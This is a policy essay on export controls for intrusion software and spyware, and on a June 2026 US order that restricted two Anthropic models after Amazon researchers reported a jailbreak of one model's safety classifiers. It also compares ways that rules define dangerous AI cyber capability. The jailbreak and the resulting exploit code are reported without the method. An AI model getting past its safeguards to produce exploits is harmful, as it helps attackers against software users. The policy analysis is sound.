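The known cases are mixed. Italy gave Hacking Team a broad licence covering many countries, then revoked it in 2016, so the company had to seek approval for individual sales outside the EU. The Greek government later admitted licensing Intellexa to export its Predator spyware to Madagascar. Officials in both countries could have refused the exports but at first approved them. In 2015, Switzerland went further than the Wassenaar text by requiring officials to refuse exports of internet and mobile surveillance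 products when they have reason to believe the buyer will use them for repression.

Some sellers could also avoid the controls by moving. FinFisher reportedly moved its spyware work to offices in countries outside Wassenaar after the controls appeared. Other companies stayed, and one European maker of network surveillance systems saw an advantage in being subject to export controls because it could bring political and economic support from its government.

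NSO Group, the maker of the phone spyware Pegasus, did not need to move because it was already in Israel, where the government has applied the Wassenaar control loosely. Hinck describes how Israel tried to define intrusion software more rigorously in early 2016, then within months introduced a policy that substantially reduced the licence requirements. In *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*, Korzak (2025) also finds that Israel's controls are less strict than those Wassenaar members agreed in 2013.

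Korzak's article draws on a white paper that UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published the same year. Korzak argues that export controls have inherent limits in this market because the Wassenaar entries cover only a small part of the technology, each state makes its own licensing decisions, and companies can go where the rules are weaker. These limits would remain even if the definitions were perfectly worded.

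Export controls could also do little about how governments inside the EU used spyware. In 2021 an international group of journalists reported that some of these governments were using Pegasus, and the European Parliament set up the PEGA Committee to investigate. The committee's 2023 report found that governments had used spyware against critics and political opponents, in some cases for "purely political purposes". Export controls apply when a product leaves a jurisdiction, not when a government uses what it has bought, and the EU does not require a licence to send most surveillance products from one member state to another.

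In 2021 the EU strengthened its export law so that its authorities can require a licence for an unlisted surveillance product if the buyer may use it for repression or serious human rights violations. As of September 2025, Bromley and Maletta knew of no report that any authority had used this power to notify a company that it needed a licence.

Online services may create another gap in the controls. BIS does not regard running software on an American server as an export, which helps a consultant who tests a foreign client's network from home. Some spyware sellers also appear to offer their products online without giving customers a copy. Whether those sellers need licences at all may depend on how governments treat such arrangements.

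The United States had more effect by restricting specific companies. In November 2021 BIS put the Israeli companies NSO Group and Candiru on its Entity List, which requires exporters to get a licence before supplying listed companies with American goods, software or technology. It added Intellexa and related companies in July 2023, and the Treasury imposed financial sanctions on people and companies connected with Intellexa in 2024. Bromley and Maletta write that observers widely credit these measures with a significant impact on the companies, helped by visa restrictions and limits on US government purchases of spyware. NSO was still trying to get off the list in May 2025, when the Trump administration reportedly refused to remove it.

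The Entity List names specific companies, so officials don't have to write a definition that covers a company's software and no one else's. It also reaches any foreign seller that needs American suppliers. But BIS usually acts after the abuse has come to light, while licensing can in principle stop a sale beforehand.

### Did the backlash save defence or delay a needed control?

Supporters of the backlash can point to the rule that replaced the 2015 proposal. It allows nearly all the exchanges researchers had feared losing, and it drew few complaints. Without the backlash, BIS would probably have had less reason to renegotiate the text or create such a broad exception.

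The European figures weaken the claim that the backlash saved defensive work from disaster. If the 2013 wording had been as harmful as American companies said, there should have been more evidence of harm in Europe after three years under it. The companies could answer that the American draft was much stricter than European law. That is a good reason to rewrite the draft, but a weaker reason to reopen the international agreement.

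The opposing view is that the backlash delayed a needed control by six years. The digital rights group Access Now had found both 2013 surveillance controls narrowly tailored. Korzak argues that the dispute in the United States overshadowed human rights concerns there for several years and held back international progress. While the United States, the largest member, refused to apply the control, other states had less reason to strengthen it.

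However, the delay probably did little direct harm. Bromley and Maletta identified 43 companies making spyware in August 2025, and only one was in the United States. Israel had 11, Italy nine and India five. The count may have been different in 2015, but an American export rule would not have covered NSO's sales from Israel or Hacking Team's from Italy. BIS could also use the Entity List throughout the period without an intrusion software rule.

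The backlash explains only part of the delay. Wassenaar members agreed on the revised text less than two and a half years after the Commerce Department withdrew its proposal. The department then took almost four more years to publish a rule, even though that text already exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response.

On this evidence, the backlash produced a much better American rule while allowing modestly more spyware sales, but it probably prevented less harm than its leaders claimed. Better data could overturn that judgement. European licence files from 2015 to 2017 would show how many applicants were security firms, how long they waited and how often officials refused them. Software makers could compare the number of flaw reports they received from Europe before the controls, under the original text and after the 2017 exemptions. A fall followed by a recovery would support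 the claim that the original wording harmed defenders.

To test the case for an earlier control, investigators would need records of American spyware sales between 2015 and 2022, including those that existing encryption rules allowed. They would also need to know whether other governments approved exports they would have refused if the United States had joined the control sooner. Few governments publish enough detail for this. An August 2025 law requires BIS to report to Congress each year on licence applications and enforcement, but the public will see only aggregate statistics.

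## What happened when the United States restricted two AI models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, to get an export licence before any foreign person used its two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. The department lifted the requirement 18 days later, after Anthropic had improved its safeguards and promised to cooperate more closely with the government. Officials used the same body of export rules as in 2015, but they acted through a private letter instead of a public proposal, so the restriction was already in force when outsiders began to object.

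### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic had set them to block many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

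Officials already had doubts about how Anthropic chose its partners. Some weeks earlier they had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, to get access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. According to *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026), the administration first threatened export controls over this company's access, although a source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had cut the company off without being threatened. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out.

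Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that the cyber abilities of all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of any company, were a concern.

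The administration contacted Anthropic the next day, and the two sides disagree about what followed. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and denied that Anthropic had ever refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

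The formal order reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. It was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that a named export now needs a licence, without issuing a public rule. The Commerce Department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. This one, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, covered exports to every country and transfers to foreign nationals anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic. It threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

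The deemed export rule extended the order to foreign nationals inside the United States. In 2015 companies had feared that this rule would require licences for conversations between colleagues. In 2026 the order covered, for example, an Indian citizen on a work visa in Ohio who typed a question into Fable 5. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline by 10 p.m. American citizens also lost access, although the order did not cover them.

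### How the order ended

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday, but that the two sides were reportedly working on a deal by Thursday.

The government first eased the restrictions on 26 June, when a second letter from Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list had more than 100 American institutions on it, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because officials could choose who used it. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights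 limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The same day, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, released its new model only to partners the government had approved.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return to users around the world on 1 July. Many of Anthropic's foreign partners still had to wait for Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply them, but it was coordinating with the government over which of them would get the model.

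Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed in exchange to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. The last commitment covers future models, which the order had not mentioned.

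Anthropic published a longer list of its own, saying it would give government testers early access to its most significant new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. Some of this continued testing that the company and the government had been doing for nearly two years.

The company also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. But Fable 5 then turned away more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and passed them to an older model.

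When Lutnick announced that the restrictions had been lifted, he wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). No rule required approval before a release. The president's executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary process, but the licence requirement meant that Fable 5 needed the government's approval in practice.

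### The reasons officials gave

Officials feared that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the hacking abilities it shares with Mythos 5. Lutnick's letter described the more specific danger that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the concern.

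Administration officials and Anthropic disagree about how much the bypass revealed. The officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique had led Fable 5 to identify a few software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to other models, and at least eight could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

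If that test is right, this bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check. The government's contrary claim is harder to assess. Rasser (2026) wrote in late July, in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, that the technical details were still unclear and that it was also unclear whether any third party had validated them.

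Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the decision before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. He also confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Kessler said is-informed letters do not need their approval, according to S&P Global (2026).

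Kessler did not say what the evaluation found. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The company gives no date for those tests, which may have come after the order. Still, a good result for the original safeguards would be hard to reconcile with a decision based on their weakness. The testimony is easier to accept if officials thought the model was too dangerous to spread abroad whatever its safeguards. That would also explain why the National Security Agency wanted controls before anyone had reported the bypass.

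Some people suspected that the order was retaliation against Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it tried to bar the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A White House official told Axios that the two disputes were completely unrelated. But *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. This doesn't prove retaliation, but a public rule that applied the same test to every developer would have left much less room for suspicion.

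### The case for acting fast

The best argument for the order is that the government can undo a mistaken restriction, but often no one can undo the harm from a successful cyberattack. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If the bypass worked as officials believed, anyone who learned of it could have used it the same day. A public rule would have been far too slow, since BIS allowed two months for comments alone in 2015. Rozenshtein notes that an is-informed letter avoids this delay because the licence requirement begins immediately.

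Officials also had good reasons to believe the warning. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from any damage to it, though the two companies also compete in AI. Anthropic had said that models of the Mythos class were too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards, so a report that the safeguards had failed was bound to alarm people who had believed the company. In April, unauthorised people had used information from a data breach to reach the restricted Mythos model. Sacks said the administration acted "reluctantly" and wanted the restriction lifted once Anthropic had fixed the flaw.

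Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, partly supported the order. According to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order* (2026), he said the administration was right to treat advanced AI cyber capabilities as a national security issue, but warned against disadvantaging the people who defend critical infrastructure. Even Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it argued that this should happen under a statute, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

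All this supports a quick order to suspend Fable 5. It explains less well why the order also covered Mythos 5, whose users were already trusted partners and faced fewer safeguards. Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected Chinese access to Mythos, which would explain the wider order. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the bypass.

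The need for speed also doesn't explain why the restriction had no end date or published conditions for lifting it. Rasser proposes a new agency that could act quickly without these faults. It would have 72 hours to check a specific claim against tests it had already run on the model, and could then impose a temporary remedy. The order would lapse unless the agency published written findings within 30 days. For a narrow jailbreak, the remedy might be a patch and closer monitoring, with a shutdown only for the gravest threats. Congress would have to create the agency and give it these powers.

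### The legal basis

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick's letter relied on two powers. The first comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it. The second comes from BIS's own regulations and applies when an item might reach military intelligence users in listed countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the models' reported abilities gave that concern a factual basis, but they knew of no precedent for using this second power to restrict every foreign person worldwide. Neither power refers to intrusion software, so the exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and incident response that defenders had won in 2017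 did not help Anthropic's customers.

It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. The customer sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, stay on the company's servers. BIS has long treated the use of software on an American server as outside its rules, and three advisory opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, are still on its website. For foreigners inside the United States, the order depends on whether an answer "releases" the model's technology to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that calling an answer a release would be a considerable stretch, since BIS has written that merely potential access is not a release. The government could argue that a rival can train its own model on the answers to huge numbers of questions, a method called distillation. But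 the deemed export rule already exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests the government would do better to argue that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they help someone develop attack software. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not catch them. In January the House had passed a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS did not already have it.

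### The protest

Within two days of the shutdown, security professionals published the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, addressed to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Turner's *Cyber Leaders Warn Anthropic Ban Could Weaken Defenders* reported more than 50 signatories, and Reuters soon counted more than 80. The signatories included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, Sophos chief executive Joe Levy and Katie Moussouris, who had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar text and was again worried about the effect on defenders.

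The signatories conceded that Mythos-class models were good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but they disputed the claim that Fable 5 was unique. Like Anthropic, they said that other models could repeat the findings that had prompted the order. They also said that any model must judge whether code is insecure to write secure code. They wanted Lutnick to lift the order and commit the government to an open and scientific way of assessing AI risks.

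They did not agree among themselves about whether AI needs regulation. They asked only that any rules should:

- rest on scientific evaluations that industry and academics had helped to develop;
- come out of a democratic rule-making process;
- give companies a fair chance to fix problems before enforcement;
- go no further than public safety requires.

In 2026, many in the same community that had criticized the scope of the 2015 proposal were asking for a rule they could read and comment on. The 2015 proposal had followed much of the procedure they wanted, since BIS had asked for comments before putting anything into force.

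Members of Congress had similar complaints. On 18 June, House Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for identifying emerging technologies. They also asked whether other models had the worrying capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when access could return. They requested a reply by 26 June, and the first exemption came that same day.

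Kessler answered the question about interagency review in testimony in July, but lawmakers remained unhappy with the method. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies. Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington, although Christakis (2026) argued in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe.

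Legion LegalTech, an American litigation technology company with employees in Canada, had been using Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion told the court that losing the model was making its business less viable.

Legion's lawyers argued that no statute gave the department this power. They relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to have clearly authorised any agency decision of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had used that doctrine in February against the administration's emergency tariffs, according to Rasser. The lawyers also cited sanctions law, which bars the government from using emergency powers to restrict "informational materials". This argument was weaker because Lutnick had based the order on the 2018 export control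 act, not on emergency powers.

No judge ruled on the restrictions. Legion dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its law firm, Spencer Fane. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". A developer or customer who faced the same treatment would have to argue that question from the beginning.

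### The order and the 2015 proposal

| | 2015 proposal | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Draft rule in the Federal Register | Private letter to one company |
| Notice | Two months for public comment, with nothing in force | A reported 90-minute deadline, then immediate effect |
| Persons covered | All exporters of the listed products, for every destination except Canada | One company and two models, for every foreign person; in practice, every user |
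| Who objected | Security firms, software companies, researchers, human rights groups and members of both parties | Anthropic, security professionals, members of both parties and a customer in court |
| Time to reversal | About 70 days | 18 days |
| What remained | 264 public comments, the Wassenaar text that the US went back to renegotiate, and a new American rule in 2022 | Anthropic's commitments, but no general rule and no court ruling |

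The 2015 proposal never took effect, but in 2026 users lost both models at once, and most of them had to wait until the order ended to get access back. The 18 days are therefore not directly comparable with the longer time it took to correct the 2015 proposal.

The reasons for the reversals also differed. In 2015 the Commerce Department reversed course because commenters convinced it that the text was faulty. In 2026 Lutnick attributed the reversal to the progress and promises Anthropic had made in private talks. The open letter and the lawsuit may have added pressure, but the department never conceded that the order was too broad or that it lacked the authority to issue it.

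The 2015 episode also left a record that people could use. Bratus could annotate BIS's answers line by line, and the 2021 rule responded to many of the objections. The 2026 order reached the public through a leaked copy and the company's own statements. Other developers cannot learn from it how dangerous a model must be, or how weak its safeguards, for the government to send them a similar letter.

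Kessler told the House committee that he expected the government to write more rules for frontier models. He also warned that BIS could restrict the models of any company that ignored the voluntary process, S&P Global reported.

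## Can a rule describe dangerous cyber capability without covering ordinary AI models?

No rule has yet separated dangerous models from ordinary ones by wording alone, because a model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws comes from its general skill at reading and writing code. Recent American and Chinese texts define the models they cover by the computing power used in training, scores on cyber tests, a description of the capability, name, or the traits of a feared future system. A rule's effect on ordinary users depends at least as much on which acts it controls as on how it defines the models. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 covered only two models, but all their users lost access because the order controlled every use by a foreign person. Rules with much broader definitions would have left most users unaffected, because they controlled only the transfer of the model itself.

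### A repair that begins like an attack

Suppose a volunteer maintains a free software library that unpacks compressed files, and thousands of programs rely on it. The volunteer asks an AI model to find and fix any memory errors in the library and write a test. The model finds a function that copies data from a file into a fixed space in memory without checking that the data fits, so a malformed file can overwrite the memory next to that space. The model adds the missing check. Its test is a small malformed file that crashes the old version of the library and that the new version rejects.

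An attacker would begin with the same search and could use the test file to crash any program that still relies on the old version. A rule about finding vulnerabilities therefore covers the maintainer's request. A rule that covers only finished attacks would exclude that request, but it would also exclude much of the work that goes into an attack.

### Counting computation

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. One provision would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if their training took more than 10^26 operations (additions and multiplications). Engineers estimate the number of operations as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters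 exceeds this threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

A developer can calculate how much computing power a model will use before training begins, and an official can check the figure against records of how many chips ran and for how long. This avoids disputes over the meaning of a word, like the one over "rootkit" in 2015.

But the amount of computation does not directly measure hacking ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, considers computation the easiest threshold to measure but warns that more of it does not always mean more risk. A computation threshold would cover a huge model that can only translate and miss a smaller one that is good at breaking into computers. In Anthropic's June 2026 tests, its small Haiku 4.5 model could repeat the demonstration that had alarmed officials about Fable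 5, which suggests that such misses are likely. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation.

The government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and formally did so in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The same document still regulates computing power, but as something that companies buy. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to foreign data centres that will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China and other listed countries. BIS still had to exempt the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which also use a lot of computing power but which it did not consider the same kind of threat.

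### Testing for cyber capability

In his executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told agencies to develop a classified process for directly measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

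A good test of cyber capability measures what the government is worried about, so a rule based on it would cover a small model with unusual hacking skill but not an expensive translation model. However, a cyber score cannot separate attack from defence. A model that finds memory flaws quickly for attackers will also find them quickly for maintainers, so the rule will probably cover the best defensive models too.

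An overly broad test would do little harm under the executive order alone, because so little follows from the result. Developers who join the voluntary process may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. A developer whose model qualifies by mistake therefore faces a delay of a few weeks at most, and can avoid it by not taking part.

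Trump also wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or advance approval for new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence. That requirement can be reconciled with the order because the clause only limits what the order itself authorises. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and Lutnick claimed to be using such powers. The department restricted two models seven weeks before 1 August, the agencies' deadline for developing a test to measure such models.

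### How developers set their own thresholds

Developers have faced the same problem of definition in their safety frameworks, which commit them to extra safeguards once a model becomes dangerous enough. The Frontier Model Forum compared its members' cyber thresholds and found that most depend on whether a model can help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or can carry out a whole attack without human help.

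OpenAI's "High" level applies to a model that automates complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or that automates both the discovery and the exploitation of vulnerabilities useful in real operations. Meta's thresholds describe outcomes, such as breaking into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish, or finding and reliably exploiting critical zero-day flaws in popular, well-secured software "before defenders can find and patch them". Amazon considers whether a model gives help beyond what "other publicly available research or tools" already provide.

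These definitions are better than the 2013 definition of intrusion software in one respect, because they combine several conditions that ordinary work seldom meets together. The maintainer's model, for example, has found a flaw in one library but has not exploited it, and a person is supervising. The 2013 definition also had two parts, but both described techniques that legitimate security tools use, so requiring both excluded less than the drafters hoped.

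Amazon's standard of comparison with other tools also applies to the bypass that its own researchers reported in June 2026. If other models could do the same, as Anthropic said, then by that standard the bypass was weak evidence of new danger.

The thresholds are less precise than they look, however. Several depend on whether a model's help is "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum acknowledges that developers have to judge this for themselves. Its members also haven't agreed on what counts as well-protected software. A company can use such wording to guide its own decisions because it can discuss doubtful cases internally, but a legal rule with penalties needs a firmer test so that companies know in advance whether they are breaking the law.

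The developers are also mostly concerned about different attackers from those in Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, which was about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Their frameworks concentrate on what a model adds for beginners and generally contain little about skilled, well-funded groups, though Microsoft's highest level includes help for expert attackers. A model could give an expert service valuable help with one difficult step and still be of little use to a beginner, so a threshold written for beginners might not cover it.

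### Describing the technology in words

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, named two that concern hacking:

- The ministries would prohibit the export of "AI-driven malicious code generation and mutation technology". Mutation presumably means rewriting malware so that security products no longer recognise it.
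- They would require a licence for "AI-assisted vulnerability discovery technology".

The ministries sensibly put the stricter control on making malware. A commerce ministry spokesperson said this technology could help attack critical infrastructure, military systems and core government systems, or get around national security defences. But "AI-assisted vulnerability discovery" exactly describes what the maintainer has asked for, and almost any model that is good at programming can do some of it. The word "malicious" is of limited help, because the same file can be a test or a weapon, depending on who uses it. The spokesperson gave no thresholds for either technology.

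Other entries in the draft do have numbers. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from a Chinese current affairs magazine, lists them. The core technology of a large general model would need a licence if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

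A model can exceed a size threshold while falling well below a computation threshold. Many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count towards N in the 6 × N × D estimate of training computation. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, uses 100 billion for each token and is trained on 30 trillion tokens. Its training takes about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, less than a fifth of the computation threshold, but its exporter would need a licence because of its size.

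When a rule covers any model that meets one of several conditions, adding conditions can only bring in more models. The Frontier Model Forum instead suggests requiring a model to meet two conditions. Officials or developers would use training computation to pick out models worth examining, then check whether those are materially more capable than a reference model. The second test would exclude some models that are merely large. This approach would still miss a small model with unusual hacking skill, because nobody would examine it.

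The draft also covers agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. An agent's planning technology would need a licence if it can break a job into a chain of at least 20 steps and meets certain accuracy levels. So would technology that lets an agent choose reliably among 200 or more outside tools. These abilities help with booking travel and preparing accounts as well as hacking. According to 荣's article, office agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu could need licences if the companies transfer them abroad or install them there.

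This breadth is probably deliberate. The same article connects the draft with Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities blocked the sale. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the draft as part of an effort to limit transfers of tools that matter to national security and to competition with Washington. The ministry replied that such revisions are routine and target no country. The draft is much too broad if judged only as a cyber control, but a government that wants to keep valuable technology at home has good reason to cover ordinary products, because foreign companies want to buy them.

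Its exclusions offset much of this. The ministry said that customers abroad could keep using restricted models through a website, an app or an API, which lets other programs send questions to a model. Lightweight versions that run on a user's own device would also be exempt. A company would need a licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's computers, but would get automatic permission in lower-risk cases, such as installing it on its own cloud service abroad.

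The controls would not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. This exclusion is realistic, since no government can recall a file that people worldwide have downloaded, but it leaves a large gap. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported on GLM-5.3, whose Chinese developer, Z.ai, had made the weights available for download in August. In a test run by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 completed a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations, did so in 56. The draft would therefore exclude one of the strongest public hacking models while requiring licences for some office software. The ministry also promised automatic permission for new open-source releases of AI technology, so the licence requirement may not stop the next such model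 either.

The full announcement is on Xinhua's website as *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (新华网, 2026). The ministries invited comments on the thresholds and exclusions until 15 November, but unlike BIS in 2015, they imposed a requirement before the comment period ended. From the first day, companies had to register before selling the listed technologies abroad, licensing them for use there or passing control of them to a foreign owner. EconoTimes reported on 22 October that the ministries had not yet issued a final catalogue.

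### Naming two models

In June 2026, the Commerce Department avoided having to define dangerous cyber capability by naming Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in a letter to Anthropic. The Entity List also names its targets instead of describing them. Because the order named specific models, other developers knew it didn't cover their products.

The weakness of restricting a product by name is that other products may have the same dangerous ability. BIS listed NSO Group because of what that company had done, so it made sense to restrict only that company. But a hostile user who lost Fable 5 could turn to another model, and a successor with the same abilities would have needed a new letter.

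### Banning a system before it exists

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits. The bill addresses loss of control over AI in general, not only hacking, but it is the clearest example of a rule that defines what it covers by the traits of a feared future system.

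A ban on superintelligence has good reason to cover precursors, because if a superintelligent system could do irreversible harm, a ban that applied only after someone built one might come too late. But the drafters then have to describe those earlier stages, and today's models may already be in one of them. Reason magazine made that objection in November 2026 in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*.

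The wording is also hard to test in advance. Critics of the 2013 controls could test the definition against existing products, from spyware to antivirus programs. But nobody has a superintelligent system to compare with existing models, so it is difficult to tell which traits would separate the two.

The meaning of "Super Intelligence" is unsettled. BIS uses the term in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in its November 2026 chip rule, following an executive order, so government regulations now apply it to ordinary AI. A statute can define the term itself, but its drafters cannot count on the common meaning to limit the statute's scope.

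Casar has since said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) is a priority for the next Congress. The ban would target a particular activity, so it would probably not affect most users. Its drafters would still have to decide how much help from a model counts as self-improvement, because AI developers use coding models in their everyday work.

### The maintainer's request under each rule

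The table assumes that the maintainer uses a model on the developer's servers, as most people do with the strongest closed models.

| Rule | Effect on the model | Effect on the maintainer's request |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Licence needed to export private weights if training took more than 10^26 operations | None, because no weights move |
| Executive order, 2 June 2026 | Possible designation, with up to 30 days of early government access if the developer takes part | None once the model is public |
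| China's draft catalogue, October 2026 | Licence needed to transfer restricted, unpublished technology abroad or install it there | None, because access through an app or API is excluded |
| Commerce Department order, June 2026 | Licence needed before any foreign person uses Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Blocked if the maintainer relies on either model; in practice this included Americans |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (not law) | Banned if the model has a listed trait | Blocked if the model is banned |

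The American computation threshold and the Chinese draft have very different definitions, but neither would restrict the maintainer, because both mainly regulate who receives the technology. A person who asks a hosted model a question does not receive its weights. The June 2026 order went further and covered conversations with a model, much as the deemed export rule would have covered conversations between colleagues in 2015.

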